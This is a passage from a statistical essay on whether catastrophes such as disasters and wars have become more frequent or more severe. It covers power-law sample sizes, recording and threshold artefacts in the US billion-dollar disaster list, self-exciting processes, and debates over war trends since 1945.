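apart from terms that contain neither parameter. In both cases the standard error of the parameter's logarithm is approximately 1/√n, so 100 events give either parameter to within about 10 percent. Clauset and colleagues give the equivalent formula for α. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) has an exact version for small samples, α/[(1 − 1/n)√(n − 2)], which for ten events is 39 percent of α instead of 32.

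Every event adds the same amount to the precision of the estimate, whether it kills 110 people or 110,000, though the smaller event pulls α̂ up and the larger one pulls it down. If, in the example of 10 events a year with x_min = 100 and α = 1.0, officials recorded the largest 1 percent of events only as "more than 10,000 deaths", the record would lose 1 percent of its information about α. If they left those events out, and the analyst knew it, the loss would be about 22 percent. The largest events therefore carry more than their share of the information, but most of it comes from the others.

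Even a catastrophe is weak evidence of a small change in α. An event of size x multiplies the odds of α = 0.9 against α = 1.0 by 0.9(x/100)^0.1. Below about 290 deaths this factor is less than 1, which favours the old exponent of 1.0. At 100,000 deaths it is 1.8, and at ten million only 2.8. One event is therefore not enough to distinguish two power laws this similar. Taleb's book suggests that a single observation can justify the claim that violence has risen, which works if the old model made such an event practically impossible, as a thin-tailed model would.

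### Doubling the risk in two ways

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power when the true difference is 2.80 standard errors. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 limits the chance of missing that threshold to one in five. When an analyst compares two periods, the squared standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂.

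If λ doubles and the periods are equally long, n₂ = 2n₁ and the squared standard error is 1.5/n₁. The number of events needed before the change is

n₁ = 1.5 × 2.80²/(ln 2)² = 24.5,

with 49 after it. At 10 events a year before the change, that takes about 2.5 years on each side.

If α falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the number of events stays the same in both periods, and

n₁ = n₂ = 2 × 2.80²/(ln(1.0/0.9))² ≈ 1,414.

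That is 141 years on each side, for the same doubling of the risk of a 100,000-death event.

| Change | Rate of 100,000-death events | Events before | Events after | Years on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ from 10 to 20 | × 2 | 25 | 49 | 2.5 |
| λ from 10 to 12 | × 1.2 | 433 | 519 | 43 |
| λ from 10 to 11.1 | × 1.1 | 1,343 | 1,493 | 134 |
| α from 1.0 to 0.9 | × 2 | 1,414 | 1,414 | 141 |
| α from 1.0 to 0.7 | × 7.9 | 123 | 123 | 12 |

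An 11 percent rise in λ is about as hard to detect as the fall in α to 0.9, but missing it would matter little because it raises the risk of a catastrophe by only 11 percent.

These figures come from a normal approximation, and they agree closely with the exact tests. The F test for α has 80 percent power, to the nearest percent, at the sample sizes in the table. The binomial test for a doubled λ has slightly less than 80 percent, because counts are whole numbers and the test's significance level can't be set to exactly 5 percent.

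Someone who ignored severities and only counted 100,000-death events would need the same 25 before the change and 49 after it, but at one per century the first 25 would take about 2,450 years. Using severities shortens this to 141 years because the small events also provide evidence.

Real changes in frequency can be much larger than a doubling. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a database that contains 180 deadly terrorist attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006. The increase, much of it in Iraq and Afghanistan, is obvious without a statistical test. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8 percent. But in a year with 180 attacks, 8 percent is about 15 attacks, give or take 4, so even a substantial change in the share could be mistaken for chance variation.

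A change in severity can sometimes be detected sooner than a change in frequency. Detecting a fall in α from 1.0 to 0.7 takes about 120 events, or 12 years of data, on each side of the change, while detecting a rise in λ from 10 to 12 takes 43 years on each side. After the fall in α, a 100,000-death event happens about once in 13 years instead of once in 100. There is a 38 percent chance that none happens in the 12 years after the change, and the test would then have to detect the change from smaller events alone. In simulations of a larger change, from α = 3 to α = 1 halfway through 1,000 observations, Kim and Lee detected it 44 percent of the time using the 10 largest observations and 99 percent of the time using the 20 largest.

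The figures in the table assume independent events, a known x_min and a date chosen in advance. Searching for the date takes roughly twice as many events, at the critical value from Dierckx and Teugels's stock-market example. Watching many hazards at once also increases the number needed. *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) proves that a test of p series against known values of 1/α will eventually detect a change if, in at least one series, √k times the relative change exceeds √(2 ln p) by some margin, where k is the number of extremes in that series. For 20 hazards and a 10 percent change in one of them, this condition requires more than 600 extremes from that hazard.

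### Rarer catastrophes need longer records

The number of events needed depends on how rare the catastrophe is. Let M be the number of events above x_min for every catastrophe, so M = (x/x_min)^α, which is 1,000 in the example. To multiply the rate of catastrophes by R, α must fall to α(1 − ln R/ln M). When M is large, the number of events needed on each side is approximately

15.7 × (ln M/ln R)²,

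which grows with the square of the logarithm of the catastrophe's rarity. For M = 1,000 and R = 2 the approximation is about 11 percent too high, so the following table uses the exact change in ln α.

| Catastrophes as a share of events | α after the change (1.0 before) | Events needed on each side | Years at 10 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.70 | 120 | 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.85 | 590 | 59 |
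| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 1,400 | 140 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.925 | 2,600 | 260 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 5,900 | 590 |

If the risk doubles through λ, 25 events before the change and 49 after it are enough in every row.

This growth is slow enough that recording smaller events shortens the wait for enough data. If the record extended down to 10 deaths and the same power law held there, it would contain 100 events a year. A 100,000-death event would be one in 10,000, so the test would need 2,600 events on each side instead of 1,400, but they would accumulate in 26 years instead of 140. This gain depends on small events and catastrophes sharing one exponent, which is hard to check when there are few catastrophes on record.

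Seismologists have the same problem with the b-value, the slope of the distribution of earthquake magnitudes. *Minimum sample size for detection of Gutenberg-Richter's b-value* (Kamer, 2014) used simulated catalogues with b-values from 0.5 to 1.5 to calculate how many events are needed before the 5 to 95 percent ranges of neighbouring values stop overlapping. It took 95 events for values 0.4 apart, 176 for 0.3, 478 for 0.2 and 2,345 for 0.1. The last figure is higher than 1,400 mainly because Kamer's criterion has to hold across the whole range, and high b-values have larger errors. Halving the difference from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of events by 4.9, fairly close to the factor of 4 that the formula implies.

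The studies that Kamer criticises used samples of 25 to 68 earthquakes. With 50 earthquakes on each side, a test would have 80 percent power only if b fell from 1.0 to about 0.57. This fits with what *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) concludes, that many reported changes in b are due to sampling variability or incomplete catalogues.

### When only the tail changes

So far α has changed at every size above x_min. Suppose instead that nothing changes below 10,000 deaths, but α falls above that size by just enough to double the rate of 100,000-death events. The new value, α′, must then satisfy 10^(1.0 − α′) = 2, so it is about 0.70. This might happen if a safeguard that used to contain only the largest events fails.

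The common claim about large events is correct here, because smaller events provide no information about the change. The test needs 15.7/(ln(1.0/0.70))², or about 120 events above 10,000 deaths, on each side of the change. Such events happen once every ten years, so each side takes about 1,200 years. Counting 100,000-death events directly would take only twice as long.

Including the smaller events makes the change even harder to detect. An estimate of α from everything above 100 deaths would fall only from 1.000 to 0.996, because 99 percent of events come from an unchanged part of the distribution. The test would need more than 800,000 events on each side, or over 80,000 years, to detect such a small fall.

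An analyst who suspects a change in the tail therefore has to set a high threshold without knowing where the change begins. Raising the threshold leaves fewer events and can also make the periods harder to compare. *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions* (2025) studies models in which α depends on another variable, which could be the date. As the threshold rises, the remaining events increasingly come from the values of that variable where the tail is heaviest, so the variable hardly varies among them. For example, if α falls from 1.0 to 0.7 at all sizes between two equal periods, four out of five events above 10,000 deaths come from the later period.

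Some applied studies avoid the difficulty by assuming that the shape is constant. *Assessment of Future Changes in Intensity-Duration-Frequency Curves for Southern Ontario* (2017) lets the location of the distribution of extreme rainfall change over time but fixes its scale and shape, because modelling changes in them requires long records. This is sensible for a planning horizon of 40 years, but such a model can't show that the tail has become heavier.

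### What a non-significant test permits

A comparison of two decades with 100 events each would detect a fall in α from 1.0 to 0.9 only about 12 percent of the time, so a non-significant result is likely whether or not α has fallen. The confidence interval for α is more informative, because each end of it corresponds to a rate of catastrophes.

The table below shows this for records of different lengths, each with an estimate of α̂ = 1.0. We assume the event rate is known to be 10 a year.

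| Length of record | Events | 95% interval for α | Average wait for a 100,000-death event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 0.48 to 1.71 | 3 to 13,000 years |
| 10 years | 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 28 to 410 years |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 66 to 154 years |

Ten years of data give an interval for α of about 20 percent on either side of the estimate, and the rate of catastrophes at one end of that interval is 15 times the rate at the other. The same 100 events would give an interval for λ of 8.1 to 12.2 a year, across which the risk varies by a factor of only 1.5. If α was known to be 1.0 in the past, the ten-year record shows that the risk could now be anywhere from a quarter of its old level to 3.6 times that level. It would also be accurate to report "no significant change in severity", but most readers would take that as reassurance.

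Clauset and Woodard made this kind of conversion for terrorism. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, left out the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, and estimated the chance of at least one attack that large in the period. They resampled the record 10,000 times, refitted the tail each time, and calculated the chance from each fit. With x_min fixed at 10 deaths, they estimated a 30 percent chance and a 90 percent interval from 20 to 41 percent.

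Re-estimating x_min for each resample widened the interval to 18 to 67 percent. In about 15 percent of the resamples, the estimated minimum was 4 or 5 deaths, which gave a heavier tail, with α averaging 1.21 instead of 1.40. Two other distributions that fitted the data gave lower central estimates, 19 percent for a stretched exponential and 11 percent for a log-normal. An interval based on a single tail model would not reflect these differences between models.

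Clauset interprets the record of interstate wars in a similar way. The record is consistent with a constant process, which limits how much that process can have changed since the Second World War but does not rule out a change.

For risks that can spread through a whole system, as pandemics do, Taleb and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the other side and require evidence of no harm before anyone relaxes. The record of past events can't provide that quickly either. Even if α is still exactly 1.0, it takes about 700 events, or 70 years in the example, to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a fall to 0.9. Earlier evidence has to come from knowledge of how the hazard works.

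*Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage* (Emanuel, 2011) used such knowledge to simulate 1,000 century-long histories of hurricane damage with each of four climate models. Damage increased in three of the models and decreased slightly in the fourth. In the three with increases, the trend emerged from the noise after 40, 113 and 170 years, which Emanuel defines as the point when fewer than 5 percent of the simulated histories still show a downward slope. Yet the probability distributions of accumulated damage in the warming and constant climates already differed appreciably after as little as 25 years. Emanuel therefore warns against confusing when a trend becomes detectable with when it should start to affect decisions. The simulations could show the difference early because they contained 1,000 histories instead of the single one in the damage record.

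## When can one kind of change be mistaken for the other?

A longer record reduces chance variation, but it can't distinguish two changes that leave the same record. The way people select, record and group events can make a change in severity look like a change in frequency, or the reverse. It can also produce an apparent change when the hazard hasn't changed.

Several of these problems affect a well-known list of US weather and climate disasters that each cost at least $1 billion. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept the list until 2025, when the research group Climate Central took it over. The figures below are calculated from the yearly counts and costs in Climate Central's *Time Series*, which gives costs in 2026 prices.

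| Period | Events per year | Severe storms per year | Average cost per event | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.3 | 0.8 | $7.0 billion | $23 billion |
| 1990s | 5.7 | 1.6 | $6.2 billion | $35 billion |
| 2000s | 6.7 | 3.0 | $9.8 billion | $66 billion |
| 2010s | 13.1 | 7.8 | $8.0 billion | $105 billion |
| 2020–2025 | 23.0 | 15.3 | $6.6 billion | $151 billion |

### A fixed threshold

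The number of events has grown sevenfold while the average cost has hardly moved, which could mean either that disasters have become more frequent or that they have all become more costly by the same factor. Multiplying every severity by c multiplies the count above a fixed threshold x_min by c^α. The average above the threshold stays the same, because it equals x_min × α/(α − 1) when α is greater than 1 and so doesn't depend on the scale. An average of $7 billion corresponds to an α of about 1.17. With that exponent, the count would grow sevenfold if every disaster became 5.3 times as costly.

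*U.S. Billion-dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (Smith and Katz, 2013) tested an earlier version of the list, with 133 events from 1980 to 2011. The count rose by 4.8 percent a year (p < 0.00001), while the loss per event showed no trend (p = 0.74). Smith and Katz attributed the growth in total losses mainly to frequency. But they adjusted losses only for inflation, and cited studies that name growth in population and property as major causes of rising losses. If α = 1 and losses grew by 3 percent a year because there was more to destroy, that growth would account for over half of the trend in the count.

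The same threshold can also make disasters look milder. If the economy doubles and every loss doubles with it, the average recorded loss stays at $7 billion, so it halves as a share of GDP. *Roger Pielke Jr.'s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Economics from the Top Down, 2025) makes this objection to a chart in which Pielke, a political scientist, showed costs falling relative to GDP. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to citing the rising count as proof that disasters have become more frequent.

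*On tail trend detection* (De Haan, Klein Tank and Neves, 2011) proves that rate and scale are interchangeable in this way in the far tail of any heavy-tailed distribution, not only in an exact power law. At some of the 18 German and Dutch rainfall stations in the study, the probability of extreme rain rose by about 2 percent per decade. Since α is around 10 there, one could equally say that extreme rainfalls became about 0.2 percent heavier per decade.

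One check is to raise the threshold in line with what is at risk, for example by counting disasters that cost more than a fixed share of GDP. If losses have only kept pace with the economy, the trend disappears. Comparing several thresholds also helps if the distribution bends away from a pure power law. Suppose the share of events with more than x deaths is 1/(1 + x/1,000), and all death tolls double. The number of events above 100 deaths rises by 5 percent, above 1,000 by 33 percent, above 10,000 by 83 percent and above 100,000 by 98 percent. A rate change would raise all four by the same percentage. After a fall in α, the percentage increase would keep growing with the threshold instead of levelling off near 100 percent. Climate Central plans to extend the list down to $100 million, which would make this check easier.

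### One parameter for two changes

Sometimes the confusion comes from the model. In the conventional point-process form of extreme value theory, the expected number of events per year above a high level x is

Λ(x) = [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Here ξ is 1/α, σ is a scale parameter, and μ, the location parameter, is the size that events exceed once a year on average. The formula gives the rate of events above the threshold u as λ = [1 + ξ(u − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). The excesses above u have scale β = σ + ξ(u − μ). All three parameters appear in both expressions, so none of them describes only frequency.

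The earlier example of 10 events a year above 100 deaths, with α = 1, corresponds to μ = 1,000 and σ = 1,000.

| μ | σ | Events per year (λ) | Scale of excesses (β) | Average wait for a 100,000-death event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 years |
| 1,050 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 100 years |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 50 years |

Raising μ by 5 percent doubles the count and halves the scale of the excesses, but leaves the risk of a catastrophe almost unchanged. In the last row, doubling only the event rate doubles both location and scale, which most readers would interpret as larger events.

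Chakraborty and Zhang simulated 60 years of data in which the number of extremes fell from 36 in the first decade to one in the last, while their sizes rose. They used a ξ of −0.3, and when ξ is negative, a higher μ means both more extremes and larger ones. The conventional model, in which only μ changes over time, therefore couldn't fit both trends. It fit the drop in counts but wrongly showed sizes falling too. When Chakraborty and Zhang multiplied the intensity by a separate function of time, λ(t), the model recovered both trends.

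The extra function, λ(t), doesn't measure frequency on its own either, because the expected count also depends on μ. In July temperatures from a weather station in Fujian, China, the frequency and size of extremes both followed a U shape over 58 years. The fitted μ explained much of the change in frequency, and λ(t) had nearly the opposite shape to the actual counts.

A simpler approach is to give the count and the excesses separate parameters from the start. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) describes such a model, with a Poisson rate λ(t) for events above the threshold and a generalized Pareto scale β(t) for their excesses. Results published in the conventional form can still be converted to this form. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025) does this for parameters that change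 over time. Analysts can then compare the implied event rate with the actual counts.

### Missing events and unreliable sizes

If record-keepers missed half of all events regardless of size, the apparent event rate would halve and the estimate of α would stay the same. But they are more likely to miss small events, so better recording changes the estimates of both the event rate and α.

Suppose that, in the example of 10 events a year, early record-keepers caught every event above 1,000 deaths but only half of the smaller ones. They would have recorded 5.5 events a year, 18 percent of them above 1,000 deaths. Once recording is complete, there are 10 a year, 10 percent of them above 1,000, and the estimate of α rises from 0.83 to 1.00. Extrapolating would put the average wait for a 100,000-death event at 55 years based on the early records and 100 years based on the complete ones, so the risk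 would seem to have almost halved. The number of events above 1,000 deaths correctly shows no change, because it is one a year in both periods.

In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) analysed 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the EU between 1980 and 2023. Extreme losses became a smaller share of all recorded losses, but their yearly number stayed fairly stable. The researchers suggest that the total number of records grew because reporting improved and small and medium events actually became more frequent. Either change would lower the share of extremes without making a catastrophe less likely.

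A changed rule can have the opposite effect. The insurance industry's main US catalogue of catastrophes raised its minimum insured loss from $5 million to $25 million in 1997. With α = 1, that alone would remove 80 percent of the entries. Smith and Katz point out that it barely affects a list that starts at $1 billion, and setting x_min well above any threshold the record-keepers have used is a good general precaution. (Seismologists do the same when older instruments missed small earthquakes.)

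Errors in the estimated sizes can also change the count by moving events across the threshold. Pielke (2024), in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"*, reports that the number of disasters costing $1–2 billion was fairly constant until 2007 and rose sharply from 2008, which he takes as a sign of changed accounting. He also found that NOAA had added ten past events and deleted three between two versions of the list without explanation. In Climate Central's current table, severe storms of any cost rose from 18 in 2000–2007 to 53 in 2008–2015, while all other disasters rose only from 28 to 35. A change in accounting could explain these numbers only if it affected mainly storms, and a real increase in storm losses would fit them equally well.

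NOAA's estimates of uninsured losses could also drift. For hurricanes, the method that Smith and Katz describe multiplies private insurers' payments by about two, on the assumption that insurance covers half of the damage. If coverage rose from 40 to 60 percent while the multiplier and actual damage stayed the same, estimated losses would grow by half. With α = 1, the number of events above the threshold would also grow by half. Smith and Katz varied coverage at random and found little effect on the trend, but they drew the coverage rates from the same distribution every year, so their simulation does not test a steady rise.

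Recent losses can look small because they are not yet fully recorded, as when insurance claims are still being paid or companies are slow to report cyber incidents. The amount paid so far exceeds x only if both the final cost and the limit imposed by the cut-off date exceed x. If these are independent and follow power laws with exponents of 1.0 and 0.5, the recorded amounts have an exponent of 1.5, so the tail of the losses looks much thinner than it is. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* corrects for this in French insurance claims using a marker that shows whether each amount is final. The correction recovers how the frequency of extremes varies over time, but not its absolute level.

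### Merged and split events

Counting storms, wars or attacks by the same hackers requires deciding where one event ends and the next begins. Suppose a new rule merges the 10 events a year in the example into five random pairs and adds up the deaths in each pair. The number of events halves and the share above 1,000 deaths rises from 10 to 24 percent, but events above 100,000 deaths still come about once a century. When tails are this heavy, a very large total nearly always comes from one very large event, and adding a typical event to it makes little difference.

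Splitting events can be harder to notice. If a new rule divides every event into equal halves, it multiplies the exceedance rate at every size by 2^(1−α). This looks like a 41 percent rise in frequency when α = 0.5, but leaves the record looking the same as before when α = 1.

Climate Central's table lists at most one drought and one wildfire for any year since 1980, presumably because the compilers enter a whole season as a single event. Under such a rule, a doubling in the number of fires would raise the cost of the season's entry without adding to the count of events. An analyst can check how much a result depends on the rule by repeating the count under several definitions, such as one event per day, week or season.

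### Several causes in one list

A list of catastrophes often combines hazards with different tails. Suppose a new hazard with α = 2 adds 10 events a year to the original 10 with α = 1. The count doubles, and the estimate of α for the whole list rises to 1.33. Someone who fitted a single power law would expect a 100,000-death event once in 500 years. The true average wait is still 100 years, because the new hazard almost never produces an event that large.

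A similar shift has happened in the American list, where severe storms account for about three quarters of the rise in the count since the 1980s. In Smith and Katz's data, severe storms cost $2.2 billion each on average, compared with $13.5 billion for tropical cyclones. If each type of disaster had kept its average cost from those data, the shift towards severe storms would have lowered the overall average by almost 40 percent. The overall average fell by only about 6 percent, which suggests that disasters of a given type have become costlier, though a few huge hurricanes strongly affect these averages.

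Even the shift towards storms could result from a scale change. The average costs correspond to an α of about 1.8 for severe storms and 1.1 for tropical cyclones, so the same growth in losses raises the number of severe storms above the threshold by a larger factor. If every loss became five times as large, the number of severe storms would rise about 19-fold and the number of tropical cyclones about sixfold. The actual increases from the 1980s to 2020–2025 were 19-fold and fivefold. With only eight storms and seven cyclones in the 1980s, the match could be a coincidence. Still, a change in the mix of disasters does not prove a change in how often each kind happens, and the threshold needs checking separately for each cause.

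### Events that set off other events

The baseline model's assumption of independence fails in a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, where each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Hautsch and Herrera (2015), in *Multivariate Dynamic Intensity Peaks-Over-Threshold Models*, use a version that, for a single series, has the rate

λ(t) = λ₀ + b × sum of a e^(δy − a(t − s)) over past events,

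where s is the time of a past event and y its size relative to the threshold. The background rate is λ₀, b sets the strength of the effect and a how fast it fades. If δ is positive, larger events have a stronger effect.

When δ = 0, each event directly sets off b others on average. With b = 0.5, the overall rate is λ₀/(1 − b), twice the background rate, and over long periods the variance of the count is 1/(1 − b)² = 4 times that of a Poisson process. A test that assumes independence and is designed to give 5 percent false alarms would then give about 33 percent. A change in b can also be mistaken for a change in the background rate. The average cluster size helps to tell them apart. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* obtains it from an estimate of how strongly extremes cluster. If the average cluster size doubles while the number of clusters stays the same, the extra events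 were set off by other events.

If larger events set off more follow-up events, an increase in severity can raise the number of events. Suppose 6.2 events a year arise independently, each event below 1,000 deaths sets off 0.2 others on average, and each larger one sets off two. With α = 1.0, the total is 10 events a year. If α falls to 0.7, a larger share of events exceeds 1,000 deaths and the total rises to 14 a year, even though independent events are no more frequent.

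Financial losses show this kind of dependence. Hamidieh, Stoev and Michailidis (2012), in *Intensity-based estimation of extreme loss event probability and value at risk*, modelled daily falls in the oil price of more than 2.65 percent, which happened on 100 of 1,000 trading days up to 4 November 2008. The last of these falls exceeded the threshold by 3.67 percentage points, and the model gave a 24 percent chance of another extreme fall on the next trading day. Their estimates imply that the chance would have been 16 percent if the last fall had only just crossed the threshold. Hautsch and Herrera found that large losses in stock indices made further ones more likely, that large losses tended to follow large ones, and that losses after a long quiet period tended to be smaller.

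The likelihood in such a model can still be split into a timing part and a size part, which Hautsch and Herrera estimate separately. But the timing part now depends on past sizes, so the count alone no longer gives the best estimate of the rate. Ross and Markwick also let the distribution of sizes differ between clusters, so twenty losses in one crisis are weaker evidence of a lasting change in severity than twenty losses from separate crises would be.

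A simple way to check for clustering is to look at the waiting times between events. In a Poisson process these are independent and exponentially distributed, but in Hautsch and Herrera's data they were neither. To find out whether an event's size affects the timing of later events, an analyst can fit the self-exciting model and test whether δ is zero. Comparing λ₀ between periods then shows whether more events are starting independently.

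### Yearly totals

Yearly totals combine frequency and severity. The six US disasters of 2005 cost $284 billion, while the 28 disasters of 2023 cost $101 billion. The average yearly total is the event rate, λ, times the mean severity, so doubling either one doubles the average total.

If the variance of the totals is finite, it can in theory separate the two, because doubling λ doubles it while doubling every severity quadruples it. But a power law with α below 2 has infinite variance, and the variance in any actual record depends mostly on its worst year. The chance of a very large total is also close to the rate of single events that exceed that size. When α = 1, that rate is the same for 10 events a year above 100 deaths as for five a year above 200.

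Total losses are also too noisy to show many real changes. Smith and Katz found only weak evidence of a trend in yearly losses (p = 0.12), but a clear trend in the number of catastrophes in the same data.

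## Have wars changed in frequency or in severity?

Over the past five centuries, wars between major powers became rarer and deadlier. Researchers disagree about what has happened since 1945, partly because the two main lists of wars show conflicting trends. One shows more wars but fewer large ones, and the other shows fewer wars but just as many large ones.

### A heavier tail after 1789

Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983) lists the wars that great powers have fought since 1495. Researchers later extended the list to 1997, for a total of 118 wars. The sizes of wars with more than 10,000 battle deaths follow a power law, whose exponent α is 0.65 ± 0.1 for wars that began before 1789 and 0.35 ± 0.07 for later wars. A test of the ratio of the two exponents gives p = 0.0045, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which doesn't assume a power law, gives p = 0.022.

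This is a much larger change than the fall from 1.0 to 0.9 in the earlier example. According to the fitted curves, among wars with more than 10,000 deaths, one in 20 had more than a million deaths before 1789, and one in five did afterwards. Judging by its margin of error, the later exponent is based on only about 25 wars, so it shouldn't be extrapolated far. If it held at every size, one in 25 of these wars would have more than 100 million battle deaths.

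The researchers chose 1789 to test the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's idea that the French Revolution had transformed war by making it the business of a whole people instead of a professional army. To see whether another date would fit better, they compared the wars of the 75 years before each year with those of the 75 years after it. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level only for years between 1780 and 1790. At the 10 percent level the range widened to 1770–1810, and two weaker peaks appeared, one marking a temporary fall in severity after the Thirty Years' War and the other a temporary rise in the late seventeenth century.

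These thresholds are not adjusted for the number of years tested, though here the theory had suggested the date in advance. The 75-year window also addresses the suspicion that the two world wars produced the whole result, because a window that opens in 1790 closes in 1865, before either world war.

Population growth and better weapons could also have made wars deadlier. The results stayed the same when the researchers divided each death toll by world population, or by world income per head, in the year the war began. This is a weak check on α, because dividing by a slowly changing number mostly changes the scale, which doesn't affect α. It is a better check on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov result, which does depend on scale. Timing is a stronger argument against better weapons as the explanation, because historians usually date the effect of industry on warfare to the late nineteenth century.

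The researchers also compared interstate wars since 1816 in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and could not reject the hypothesis that the three regions share the same exponent α. They infer that cultural, political and economic differences matter little for the tail. But each region had so few wars that the test could miss a considerable difference between the exponents.

Their own explanation is mass mobilisation. Once people thought of themselves as citizens of a nation, states could raise far larger armies, and each state's recruits made it easier for its enemy to recruit. In their model, two hostile states mobilise at a rate proportional to S₁^b S₂^c, where S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of soldiers they already have. If b + c is greater than 1, mobilisation keeps accelerating. If war is also equally likely to break out at any moment of the build-up, and deaths are proportional to the number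 of soldiers, death tolls follow a power law with α = b + c − 1.

The fall in α would mean that b + c fell from 1.65 to 1.35. The researchers interpret this as stronger feedback between states, but a lower exponent makes the acceleration in the equation weaker. The tail gets heavier because the build-up spends a larger share of its time at large sizes. So the model can explain why war sizes follow a power law, but it is poor evidence that nationalism strengthened the feedback.

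### Fewer wars between major powers

Levy found that wars between great powers became less frequent but more serious in every respect except duration. The decline in frequency was not due to a shortage of great powers, since their number stays between four and eight throughout Levy's list, which Goldstein reproduces in *Data Analysis 3*.

According to *The Past and Future of War*, great powers spent 95 percent of the time fighting from 1500 to 1700, 71 percent in the eighteenth century, and 29 percent from 1815 to 1914. If wars start independently, these shares correspond to averages of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.34 wars under way at once. Shorter wars could account for part of that decline. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune reports that wars among industrialising countries were about a third as frequent between 1815 and 1914 as in previous centuries.

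A fall of that size would not have offset the change in α for the largest wars. Suppose the number of major-power wars above 10,000 deaths fell to a third while α fell from 0.65 to 0.35. Wars above 100,000 deaths would then have become a third less frequent, those above about 390,000 would have been as frequent as before, and those above 10 million would have become 2.6 times as frequent. Someone who counted wars in 1900 would have correctly found fewer of them, even though the largest had become more frequent.

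### The number of wars since 1945

No two major powers have fought a full-scale war since the Korean War, and no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in size. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace" in 1986. The psychologist Steven Pinker later made it part of a larger argument that violence has declined.

Most statistical work on the question, including Clauset's, uses the Correlates of War project's list of interstate wars. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses a newer list, Project Mars, which covers conventional wars whether or not the parties were recognised states. The figures below are calculated from the counts in these studies.

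| | Correlates of War | Project Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 252 conventional wars, 1800–2011 |
| Minimum battle deaths | 1,000 | 500 |
| All wars, earlier period | 0.46 a year (to 1945) | 1.34 a year (to 1950) |
| All wars, later period | 0.66 a year | 0.80 a year |
| Definition of a large war | at least 26,625 deaths | more than 100,000 deaths |
| Large wars, earlier period | one in 6.2 years (to 1939) | one in 15 years (to 1950) |
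| Large wars, later period | one in 12.8 years | one in 15 years |

In the Correlates of War list, wars became more frequent overall but large wars became half as frequent, so any move towards peace must have come from wars becoming less severe. In the Project Mars list, the total number of wars fell by 40 percent, while wars above 100,000 deaths continued at the same rate. The typical war did not become smaller either, since 57 percent of the later wars were above the median size for the whole period, compared with 48 percent of the earlier ones.

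The difference comes mainly from the nineteenth century. For wars before 1920, the Correlates of War list counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognised the parties as states. It therefore has no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884, which leaves out the Opium Wars. Project Mars includes many of the missing wars, so it shows a much more violent nineteenth century. But Project Mars covers only conventional warfare, so a shift towards guerrilla fighting would appear in it as a decline in war.

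Spagat and colleagues assume that wars up to 1950 arrived at a rate of exactly 1.34 a year. At that rate, the probability of 49 or fewer wars in the next 61 years is below 0.0001. The binomial test for two periods allows for the fact that the earlier rate is an estimate, and gives a probability of about 0.001. That is still strong evidence that conventional wars became less frequent.

The evidence is weaker for larger wars. For wars above the median of 4,178 deaths, Spagat and colleagues report a p-value slightly above 0.03, while the two-sided binomial test gives about 0.13. They find no good evidence of a slowdown for the largest quarter of wars, but they point out that their test could easily miss one. Even for wars above the median, the test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in frequency.

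It is also unclear whether 1950 is the right date for the change in frequency. Project Mars has 1.5 wars a year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 between 1900 and 1950, and 0.80 after that. The drop after 1950, tested alone, has a p-value of 0.07. Spagat and colleagues argue for 1950 on historical grounds. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded from the Korean War that a war between their allies could be kept limited, and that trying to conquer the other side's territory was very risky. The belief that wars could be kept limited should make wars smaller rather than rarer, but their statistical evidence is mostly for fewer wars.

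Better military medicine could have lowered battle deaths even if the fighting stayed the same. This would act as a change of scale and also remove some small wars from the count by pushing them below the minimum size. Spagat and colleagues accept that this has happened, at least in rich countries, but regard it as part of the explanation for the decline rather than an objection to it.

Clauset tested whether the rate of wars had changed and could not reject a constant rate (p = 0.13). The increase from 0.46 to 0.66 wars a year in the Correlates of War list could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

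The political scientist Bear Braumoeller analysed the same project's records in his book *Only the Dead*. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that he found states started fewer conflicts after the end of the Cold War. However, he found no downward trend over two centuries in either the number of wars or their deadliness.

### The size of wars since 1945

To test for a change in war sizes, Clauset keeps the dates of the 95 wars and gives each war a new size, drawn at random from the historical list. He then looks for periods as quiet as 1940–2003, when five large wars began. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, some 64-year period had five large wars or fewer. Periods as violent as 1914–1939, with ten large wars in 27 years, occurred in 11 percent of the histories.

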